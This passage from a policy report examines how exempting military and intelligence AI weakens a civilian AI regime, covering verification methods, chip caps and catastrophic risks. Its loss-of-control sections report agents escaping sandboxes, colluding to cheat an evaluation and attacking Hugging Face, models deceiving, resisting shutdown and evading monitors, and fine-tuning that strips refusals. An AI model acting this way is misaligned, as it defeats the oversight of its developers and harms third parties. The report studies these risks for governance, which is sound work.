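| How the agency gets its model | Did civilian rules apply to the training? | Do the civilian test results still apply? | Do the developer's live safeguards still work? |
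|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the ordinary commercial service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buys a special government version | Yes for the original model | Partly | Weakened or absent |
| Retrains a model itself | Only if the original developer had a licence | Not reliably | No |
| Trains its own model | No | There are none | No |

Agencies have reasons to move down this table. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to adapt the model to the agency's work. If a health agency needs exceptions from the normal safeguards, armed forces will need many more.

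Researchers have shown that a small amount of further training can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. An agency may also want to remove refusals on purpose, for example so that a model will help plan a cyberattack. The developer will then have tested a different version of the model from the one the agency uses.

Some benefits of civilian rules remain even when an agency heavily changes a model. If the rules made developers record how they trained the model and test it for dangerous abilities, the agency would start with a fairly well understood product. Strong protection against theft would also help keep criminals and rival states from obtaining the original. Rules about what customers may do with a model are the least likely to carry over, as the Anthropic dispute shows. The indirect benefit is therefore largest when an agency uses an ordinary product for office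 work, and disappears when a state trains a secret model from scratch.

Defenders of the exemption reply that armed forces have their own rules and reasons to be careful. Commanders do not want weapons that fail or kill their own side, as happened in 2003 when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing and a review by senior officials for many such systems. Claude also needed approvals before it could handle sensitive government information, which shows that the Pentagon does not simply install any commercial product.

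Security rules can leave military users with less capable tools than civilians have. An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, did not let users build agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The official could do in 20 minutes on a home computer what took four hours on government systems.

This reply is stronger for weapons and the protection of secrets than for the dangers that a civilian regime would mainly address. Security reviewers mostly check whether outsiders can get at the data, and weapons testers check whether a system hits the right target under realistic conditions. Neither group necessarily checks whether a general-purpose model would deceive its operators or copy itself onto other networks. Military caution also depends on who is in charge. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office overseeing operational testing to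 cut its staff by about half, and in a January 2026 order he dismissed earlier ideas of responsible AI as "utopian idealism".

### Deeks on secrecy and opaque AI

Outsiders have little chance of finding out whether military testing is good enough. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explains why in her book *The Double Black Box*. The first black box is official secrecy, which hides what national security agencies do. The second is AI itself, because even its users often cannot explain why a model produced a particular result.

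In the United States, courts and Congress are supposed to check the agencies. *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, in Virginia Law Weekly, reports that they tend to defer to the agencies instead, because they lack the agencies' expertise and often depend on them for information. AI makes this worse, because an intelligence officer who relied on a model may have no good answer when a judge asks why the officer suspected someone. A review of the book in Lawfare, a website on national security law, lists related problems, including biased data, officials who trust automated results too readily, and uncertainty over who is responsible when a result is wrong.

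In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials. A team that outsiders cannot question may repeat an error for years.

The Anthropic litigation partly supports this account. Earlier in the case, the appeals court declined to override the Pentagon's judgement during an active military conflict. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California court was less deferential. It found that the government's whole justification rested on a four-page memorandum and rejected that justification. Courts can evidently check an agency when a company has the money and the motive to sue. But both courts were reviewing how the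 government had treated a supplier, and neither had to decide whether the Pentagon had used Claude safely.

Deeks suggests that less traditional checks, such as foreign allies, can supply some of the missing oversight. Allies that share intelligence or fight alongside American forces can ask how a system works before they rely on it. Suppliers could help too, because their engineers understand the models better than most judges do. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used its model, and the government treated an executive's question about one operation as a reason for distrust, which may discourage other suppliers from asking.

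An international certifying body would be in a weaker position than any of these, because it would have no security clearance, contract or right to sue, and a civilian treaty would put the agencies outside its authority.

### Shared data centres as military targets

Armed forces that run AI in commercial data centres may expose them to attack. Under the law of armed conflict, forces may attack only military objectives. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An object can qualify because of how it is used, whoever owns it. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but accepts a similar definition.

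A data centre that runs targeting software during a war could meet this definition even if most of its customers are banks and hospitals. The enemy would still have to take precautions and could not lawfully attack if the expected civilian harm was excessive compared with the military advantage. That harm is difficult to weigh for a data centre because few people may work in the building while many more may depend on its services. Lawyers disagree about how far the loss of data or online services counts as civilian harm. Cloud companies also move work between buildings, so an attacker might not know which one to hit.

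The 1977 treaty requires governments to keep military objectives away from civilians as far as feasible. Moving military AI into separate government data centres would comply with that rule and make commercial data centres safer. It would also put more of the world's AI chips in buildings that a civilian regulator could not enter.

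## Checking compliance when some sites are exempt

Inspectors outside a military base could not tell an unlicensed commercial training run inside it from lawful defence work. They would still have to confirm that nobody was hiding regulated work in buildings they could not enter.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declared uses of compute follow the rules, and that it has no large undeclared uses, whether in hidden data centres or in known ones. An exempt site fits neither task well, because its location may be widely known but nobody outside the government can ask what its chips are used for.

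The exemption also makes it unclear what would count as cheating, because a state may train any model it likes for its own armed forces. Moving chips to a military base would break the rules only if the treaty limited such transfers or if the work done there was really commercial.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare military technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on a technology's physical features, how similarly people develop and deploy the two versions, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An agreement needs closer inspection when military and civilian uses look alike, but close inspection of a widely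 used technology exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

They applied this to 24 technologies, some of which moved from one category to another over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreement possible with little or restricted inspection: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970 |

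Long-range missiles became easier to control by agreement as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, it wanted to inspect both because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites became harder to control over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

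Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control its military uses to fail. AI does score badly on both of their scales. Its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, because a bank and an army can use the same model with little change. It is also widely integrated, because armed forces use AI for so many tasks that an inspector who examined one system could learn about several others.

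This is a forecast, however, because AI was not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does. They also treat AI as a single technology, although models and hardware pose different problems. AI hardware, like nuclear technology, is hard to classify by use but concentrated in relatively few places, where inspectors can count it. The resemblance is limited because a large data centre also holds the secrets of many unrelated customers.

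For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use them instead of whether states possess them. They accept that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That delay may be tolerable when a drone crosses a border, but much less so when a model has escaped its operators' control.

### How much inspection a state will accept

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses a mathematical model to explain why states so often reject inspections. In the model, one state could arm in secret, and another wants to make sure that it doesn't. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much.

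Leaving out their discount for future payoffs, the inspected state has no reason to cheat secretly if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that inspectors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for compliance, which the state loses once others discover the cheating. *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying.

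With invented values of 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, inspectors need at least a 33 per cent chance of catching the work in each period if *λ* is 10 per cent, and at least a 59 per cent chance if *λ* is 15 per cent. A government that would accept no more than a 50 per cent chance of detection could make the agreement if *λ* is 10 per cent but not if it is 15 per cent.

A large stock of exempt chips would raise *λ*, because a state with the hardware already installed could move quickly. The exemption would also keep *τ* low at those sites, where other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence gathering. Exempting military sites therefore protects secrets but makes violations harder to detect.

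Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be mildest when civilian firms own the inspected sites and much about the country is already public, and most severe when the armed forces run the sites. This supports starting with civilian AI, since a commercial data centre usually holds fewer military secrets than a base. The advantage shrinks as armed forces rent more space in commercial data centres.

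### Nuclear safeguards and paragraph 14

Nuclear inspectors have had rules for exempt material for half a century. Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a standard text called INFCIRC/153. The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, starting when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel. Its aim is to detect in good time whether a country has diverted a significant quantity to weapons or unknown purposes.

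The main method is bookkeeping. Each country divides its facilities into accounting areas and records what enters and leaves them. Inspectors take their own measurements and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Seals and cameras help them keep track between visits. Because no measurement is exact, they also state the margin of error.

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets a country remove material from safeguards for a military use other than nuclear weapons, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. *Legal Foundations of Safeguards*, a training course from PNNL, an American national laboratory, calls this the "non-application of safeguards". The country must tell the IAEA about the use and confirm that this use breaks no promise to keep the material peaceful and that the material will not go into weapons. The country and the agency then agree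 on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.

The country must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency consents only to the timing, procedures and reporting, and has no right to classified information about the military activity.

An AI treaty could adopt most of these conditions. A government would declare how many chips were exempt, for what general purpose and for how long. That would be stricter than the EU AI Act or the Council of Europe convention, neither of which makes governments report the size of their exempt military work.

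Australia is testing how paragraph 14 works in practice. Under AUKUS, its security partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to acquire eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. In June 2026 the partners said that Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating the arrangement, including how to set up the accounting area (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Any other business (AUKUS partners’ update)*, 2026). Inspectors had already used extra access rights and collected environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared nuclear work. An earlier statement from the embassy and mission said that Britain and the United States cannot transfer nuclear material to Australia until the arrangement is in place.

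The arrangement is politically sensitive. China has insisted on putting AUKUS on the IAEA board's agenda, and Britain was still answering criticism there in September (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026)). The AUKUS partners reply that the treaty's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the board will receive the finished arrangement. InDepthNews, a critic of the process, expects the arrangements for Australia and Brazil to set precedents for other countries. South Korea may be one of them, since it also plans nuclear submarines (The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026)).

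Almost five years after AUKUS was announced, Australia, which already accepts wide inspections, was still negotiating how to exempt a limited amount of nuclear fuel. If an AI treaty left such details until later, its exempt sites could go without any checks for years.

INFCIRC/153 also does not bind the countries most important to AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and lets them keep their weapons programmes outside safeguards. A civilian AI regime would give every member similar freedom for military and intelligence uses.

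A declared total of exempt chips would also reveal less than a declared total of submarine fuel. Reactor fuel stays in a submarine for years and has one use. A chip on a military base can help train a new model every few months, and the finished models can leave the base without the chip. Even if the chips later return to civilian use and the register balances, nobody outside the base will know what they were used to produce.

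### What Iraq's hidden programme changed

Bookkeeping works only for material and sites that inspectors know about. Iraq had a safeguards agreement when it built the secret sites that became known after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded by looking for undeclared activity as well as checking declared material. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the agency approved in 1997, requires countries to report more of their nuclear work and lets inspectors visit more places. It also covers some small quantities of material that are exempt from normal accounting. The version for EU countries, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and others, requires governments to report how much of this exempt material they have, where it is and how they use it.

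However, countries can refuse the protocol. A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not include it, although the head of the IAEA called the inspection terms "very satisfactory" (nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (2026)).

Defectors and opposition groups have exposed several programmes that inspectors missed. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount.

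Iraq also shows how secrecy can mislead other countries. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the government. Because of the obstruction, inspectors could never reassure other countries that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Similarly, a rival could assume that a closed military data centre contained a dangerous project when it was only running logistics software.

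### Verification methods for AI

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work, by which they mean the use of thousands of chips for several months. The last column of the table shows how each might work at an exempt site.

| Method | What it does | Readiness | Use at an exempt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does for confidential analysis | Needs research; may require new chips | Only if the armed forces accept such chips |
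| Network taps | Intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research; could fit existing chips | Would handle classified data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research; could fit existing chips | Less intrusive, but the government would have to declare the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Ready with little preparation | Staff may face prosecution for revealing secrets |
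| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff report | Ready with little preparation | Staff could decline to discuss classified work |
| National intelligence | Gathers evidence without the other country's help | Already in use | Possible, but of uncertain reliability |

The verification methods that are ready depend on people, and official secrecy weakens those methods most. Technical methods might suit a secret site better, because a device could check the work without showing it to an inspector. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

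Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach similar conclusions in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most other methods need years of research. One possible exception is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can check or restrict the chip's work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing suitable network taps, which they associate with FlexHEG, as an open problem.

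Both groups would track chips from the factory as well as looking for data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, with national intelligence agencies searching for violations. They would also take apart a random sample of finished devices to see whether anybody had tampered with them. If inspectors examine one device in 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one of *n* compromised devices is:

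1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance that sampling finds at least one compromised device is under 10 per cent if 100 devices are compromised, 63 per cent if 1,000 are, and more than 99 per cent if 5,000 are. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a plan to compromise a whole data centre than a plan to steal a single model, which might require compromising only one device.

Rivals would also have to trust the secure hardware itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest, among other options, putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their results differ. In their illustrative example, this raises overhead from 5 to 10 per cent, which seems a modest increase if the design works.

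Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Under one missile treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. There is no comparable test for whether an AI model will cause harm. Chip counts and power readings are physical measurements too, but they can only show how much computing is possible or has taken place.

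These proposals all cover state projects. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments play a major role in AI development and are willing to give inspectors substantial access. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their methods could verify, and want every known data centre to account for its computing. Aarne and Petrie consider checks on sensitive facilities and military systems. A civilian regime could use the same equipment, but much of this verification depends on access to state sites, which the regime would not have.

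*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development by two rival countries. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country could advance if it secretly resumed work, and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's main example, the country that is behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six months two years later. Monitoring therefore has to improve over time, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile for about 32 months.

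Gan's dates come from assumed values and are not predictions. The model also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets that inspections might reveal. But the mechanism applies to exempt sites under any agreement that limits training. If a government keeps adding chips to a closed site, checks that were good enough when it signed may not be a few years later.

### A stock of 100,000 exempt chips

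Inspectors could account for chips much as they account for nuclear material. Suppose a country starts the year with 1 million civilian AI chips, acquires 300,000, scraps 50,000 and transfers 100,000 to military sites. It should have 1,150,000 left. If inspectors find only 1,147,000, 3,000 are missing.

The missing chips could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, assuming, as in the calculation for licensed data centres, that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40 per cent of that speed. That total is nine times the licensing threshold suggested in 2023, so inspectors would have good reason to look for the chips.

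The 100,000 exempt chips are all in the accounts, but they could do far more:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is:

4 × 10^19 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about 300 times the suggested threshold and about 60 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4. The site would pass the threshold in about seven hours. In this example, accounting for every civilian chip would still leave unmonitored more than 30 times the computing power of the missing chips.

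A stock of this size is plausible. If Congress granted the Pentagon's request for $46 billion for computing infrastructure and half went on chips at $30,000 each, the Pentagon could buy more than 760,000. Foreign governments would probably notice a site with 100,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would use some 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. But the site would be legal, and its electricity use would not show whether it was training one large model or running thousands of copies of an existing one.

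### Ways to limit exempt computing

A cap on exempt chips would be the easiest limit to check. Inspectors could compare the declared total with factory and import records, and watch what entered the site without going inside. START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, offers a precedent. Wasil and colleagues describe how inspectors stayed at certain missile sites around the clock and examined every vehicle and container large enough to hold a restricted item. AI chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors would have to search more deliveries, and armed forces might object.

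The difficulty is that a cap low enough to prevent large training runs would leave armed forces with very little computing power. On the same assumptions, the caps would be:

| Training run to prevent within 90 days | Maximum number of exempt chips |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 320 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 |

To prevent runs of the same size over a whole year, the caps would have to be about a quarter as high. No major military power is likely to accept a cap of 320 chips, or even 3,200. A cap of 100,000 might be acceptable and would stop exempt sites from growing without limit. But it would still allow a training run as large as Grok 4's in less than five months. As with licensed data centres, a limit on total computing speed would work better than a fixed number of chips.

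A ban on large training runs at exempt sites would address the danger more directly. Armed forces could keep as many chips as they needed to run models, but they would have to get their largest models from licensed developers. Inspectors could enforce the ban by restricting the data links between groups of chips, a method that Scher and Thiergart consider promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the site. The slow connection can carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data that training across many groups requires.

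A group of 128 chips would need about 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so no group could exceed the suggested threshold within 90 days. Scher and Thiergart think this restriction would require only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, but no access to the code. Inspectors could check the cables before the armed forces loaded any secret data, seal the equipment, and return to examine the seals. New training methods that need less communication would weaken the restriction. The restriction would also do little to prevent further training that makes an existing model more dangerous, because such training can take much less computing.

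Governments may object to the ban more than to the inspections, because they would have to give up training their own frontier models and depend on companies that, like Anthropic, might refuse some military uses. The ban would also mean that the treaty restricts some military AI.

Sealed monitoring would let armed forces train large models under certain conditions. Devices inside the site would record network traffic, power use or the work of each chip, and send out only a simple result, such as whether a training run had exceeded an agreed size or a model had passed a required test. In principle, this option would reveal the least and restrict legitimate work the least, but it is also the furthest from being ready. The host government would worry that the devices were secretly built to steal secrets, and other governments would worry that the host had tampered with them.

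A cap is the only one of these limits that states could begin to apply with existing methods. Even a generous cap would require governments to declare their exempt chips. States could add restricted data links if trials showed that they worked, perhaps with a higher cap for sites that accepted them. The higher cap would give armed forces a reason to let inspectors in before the secret work began.

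## Whether a civilian regime could prevent catastrophe

Even with a cap on exempt chips, a civilian regime would supervise only some of the projects that could cause a catastrophe. Criminals or terrorists could misuse a model, and a company or a state project could lose control of one. Armed forces could let AI turn a crisis into a war, and a small group could use AI to seize power. National regulators would have the most authority over misuse and accidents at companies, and the least over state projects and war.

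Nobody can say how likely any of these is. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

Civilian rules should be most effective against people who want AI's help to break into a power grid or make a pathogen, because they will usually get that help from a commercial service or a downloaded model. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring licences before training and again when the developer gives customers access.

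The evidence of danger is strongest for cyberattacks. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could have crashed a machine by sending it two packets of data. The makers of the Firefox browser used advanced models to help fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The developers of the most capable models have voluntarily limited access to selected organisations, and a licence could make such limits compulsory.

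Restricting the best models gives defenders limited time to repair their software. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Both models are Chinese, so a regime without China would give defenders perhaps half a year before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

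Biological weapons are harder to judge. According to the UN panel, AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to develop and use an engineered pathogen, but scientists still poorly understand the size of the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a separate review by international experts, also found substantial uncertainty, because making such a weapon involves practical difficulties that AI does not remove (Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*). If these difficulties already stop most attackers, licensing models will prevent fewer attacks than supporters of licensing hope.

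A civilian regime would also fail to cover tools that criminals steal from governments. In 2017 hackers published EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the NSA had secretly developed. Within weeks, other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to some 150 countries, disrupting British hospitals and many other organisations. An intelligence agency's hacking model would be outside the regime until it was stolen, when licensing would be too late to help.

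### Loss of control inside a company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised message board to cooperate on cheating in an evaluation, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack to try to get the answers (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

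OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching parts of the internet it was not allowed to use. Another team found related activity on 27 June, and an outage on the message board set off a security incident on 5 July. The attack came on 11 July, and OpenAI needed another week to work out what was happening. It has since shut down and quarantined the main model involved, so the loss of control was temporary.

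A legal duty to report such behaviour could have alerted a regulator about six weeks before the attack, but only if OpenAI's staff had understood what they saw in May. The regulator would then have had an enormous amount of material to review. The three outside investigators had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries, and relied heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part.

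Legal powers would have made a clearer difference afterwards. OpenAI chose the investigators, confined them to the period from 26 June to 13 July and did not give them access to the unreleased model that ran 95 per cent of the agents. A regulator with the power to demand evidence would not have had to accept those limits.

Tests before release can keep an unsafe model from reaching the public. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Jackson approves of the decision but objects that a private company made it alone. A company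 with less money or a closer competitor might have decided differently, and a licensing regime would take away that choice.

The same tests may become less reliable. The UN panel warns that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can produce misleading results. In laboratory experiments, some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel concludes that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI.

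Developers therefore depend more on watching what agents do. They often use a second AI model to read an agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) or both, and to block harmful steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report AISI's measurements of how well this monitoring works on new models before release. Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it warned of the problem in May.

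AISI also reported in December that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, these tests measure what they can do, not how often they would try. But if this trend continued, a licence requiring companies to monitor their agents would achieve less each year.

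### Whether the rules would reach internal use

A company can use a model for months without selling it. According to the UN panel, AI reportedly writes 75 per cent of developers' new code, and that work requires access to the company's own systems. A civilian regime that regulated only sale and deployment to customers would have had no authority over the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Withholding a product, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, does not necessarily stop a company from using the model itself.

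Existing laws only partly cover developers' internal use of their models. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they do not need permission before starting that use. The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, but under recital 97 the most powerful general-purpose models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If a company used an unreleased model to write its software, it could claim the exemption for development, but a regulator could reasonably treat the work as use of the model.

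The IAIO's licences would do better because they begin before training. The trade rules would also help, because the proposed import ban covers any AI used to develop a product, including an unreleased model that wrote the product's code. But a single approval before training is not enough, because developers discover some abilities only afterwards. Regulators would need a second check when staff first connected a new model to the internet or let it change important code, and a third before release.

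They would also need a way to know when those moments came. Trager and colleagues rely on data-centre operators to report what their customers do, but the largest developers increasingly own or control their data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves, which is unreliable. Inspectors inside the company, or protected channels for its employees to report through, would be more reliable.

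### Loss of control in a state project

A state project could lose control of a model in the same way a company could, and the civilian regime would have no authority to prevent it or to demand a report afterwards.

AISI's experience shows that public employees can make the same mistakes. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. It had given them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations. It had resumed most of the work by October.

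AISI is a civilian body that most of the definitions compared earlier would cover. It published what went wrong and could publicly ask Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for help. A secret military project might fix a fault just as quickly, but other governments and companies would not learn from it, and the project's managers would face less pressure to stop work in the meantime.

Secret projects do have one advantage, in that they often run on networks without an internet connection, which would have blocked the routes that OpenAI's and AISI's agents used. But such isolation is imperfect. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian uranium enrichment plant, apparently on USB drives, and later spread to ordinary computers around the world. An agent built for offensive hacking would also have to leave its isolated network to reach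 its targets.

### Escalation between armed forces

AI could cause a war even if it followed its instructions. If one country's software detects an attack and recommends a response within seconds, its rival has to decide just as fast or risk losing its forces. Commanders on both sides then have less time to notice a mistake. When a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles in 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to question the warning and correctly judged it a false alarm.

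Robin Geiss of UNIDIR warned in October 2026 that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", even in nuclear matters, ABC News reported. He did not give measurements. Evidence about real systems is mostly secret, and the UN panel could not cover the subject because its mandate excludes military AI. The panel also considers chemical and biological misuse outside its remit when armed forces are involved.

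A civilian regime would not address this danger directly. Testing might make a commercial model more reliable before an army bought it, but licences would not govern whether a commander could connect it to a missile warning system, or how much time an officer must have to question its advice.

Civilian rules could help indirectly by delaying military customers, which would give governments longer to agree on safeguards for nuclear command. This benefit would disappear if armed forces responded by training their own models.

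### Seizure of power

A leader or faction trying to take over a country has always needed many soldiers, police, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI could do enough of their work, a small group might need very few people. That group could be the current government, part of its security services, or the managers of an AI company.

There is little evidence on the danger of an AI-enabled coup. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mentions it only in passing, warning that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and that AI lets governments and businesses watch whole populations. It also cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. That suggests that states can influence models through their training text, but such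 influence is much less serious than a coup.

Civilian rules could help against a company. A regulator could check during training that nobody has given a model a hidden loyalty to its owners, require several people to approve access to the most powerful versions, and keep records that managers cannot alter.

The same rules might make matters worse if the threat came from a government. The government would appoint the regulator and exempt its own intelligence services. It could grant licences to loyal firms, refuse them to others, and move a model built to watch its citizens into the exempt sector. The IAIO could require an independent regulator and courts for certification. But some states with frontier developers would fail that test, and founders who wanted China in the regime would be reluctant to adopt the requirement.

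### A simple calculation of total risk

Let *C* be the risk from civilian AI before the regime begins and *S* the risk from state AI. The regime removes a share *e* of the civilian risk, but its rules also add a risk *m* to the exempt sector, because some dangerous work moves there. The new total is:

(1 − *e*)*C* + *S* + *m*

The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. If *C* is 6 and *S* is 2, the total is 8 before the regime. If the regime removes half the civilian risk (*e* = 0.5) and *m* is 1, the new total is:

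0.5 × 6 + 2 + 1 = 6

If *m* is 4, the total rises to 9, and the regime has made the world more dangerous. The regime reduces the total only when *m* is less than *eC*, which is 3 here.

The value of *m* depends on how much dangerous work moves and how much more dangerous it becomes. Suppose work with a risk of 1 moves from a civilian company to a secret project. Then *m* is 1 if the project is as careful as the company was, and 4 if secrecy and haste make the work four times as dangerous.

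| Risk of the work that moves | Danger in secret, compared with before | *m* | New total (8 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | The same | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | Three times | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | Four times | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | The same | 3 | 8 |

In the last row, the regime only appears to reduce risk, because the risk that left the civilian sector is all now in the exempt military and intelligence sector.

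Stricter rules are likely to raise both *e* and *m*, so the strictest rules may not be the best. With the same values of *C* and *S*:

| Civilian rules | *e* | *m* | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
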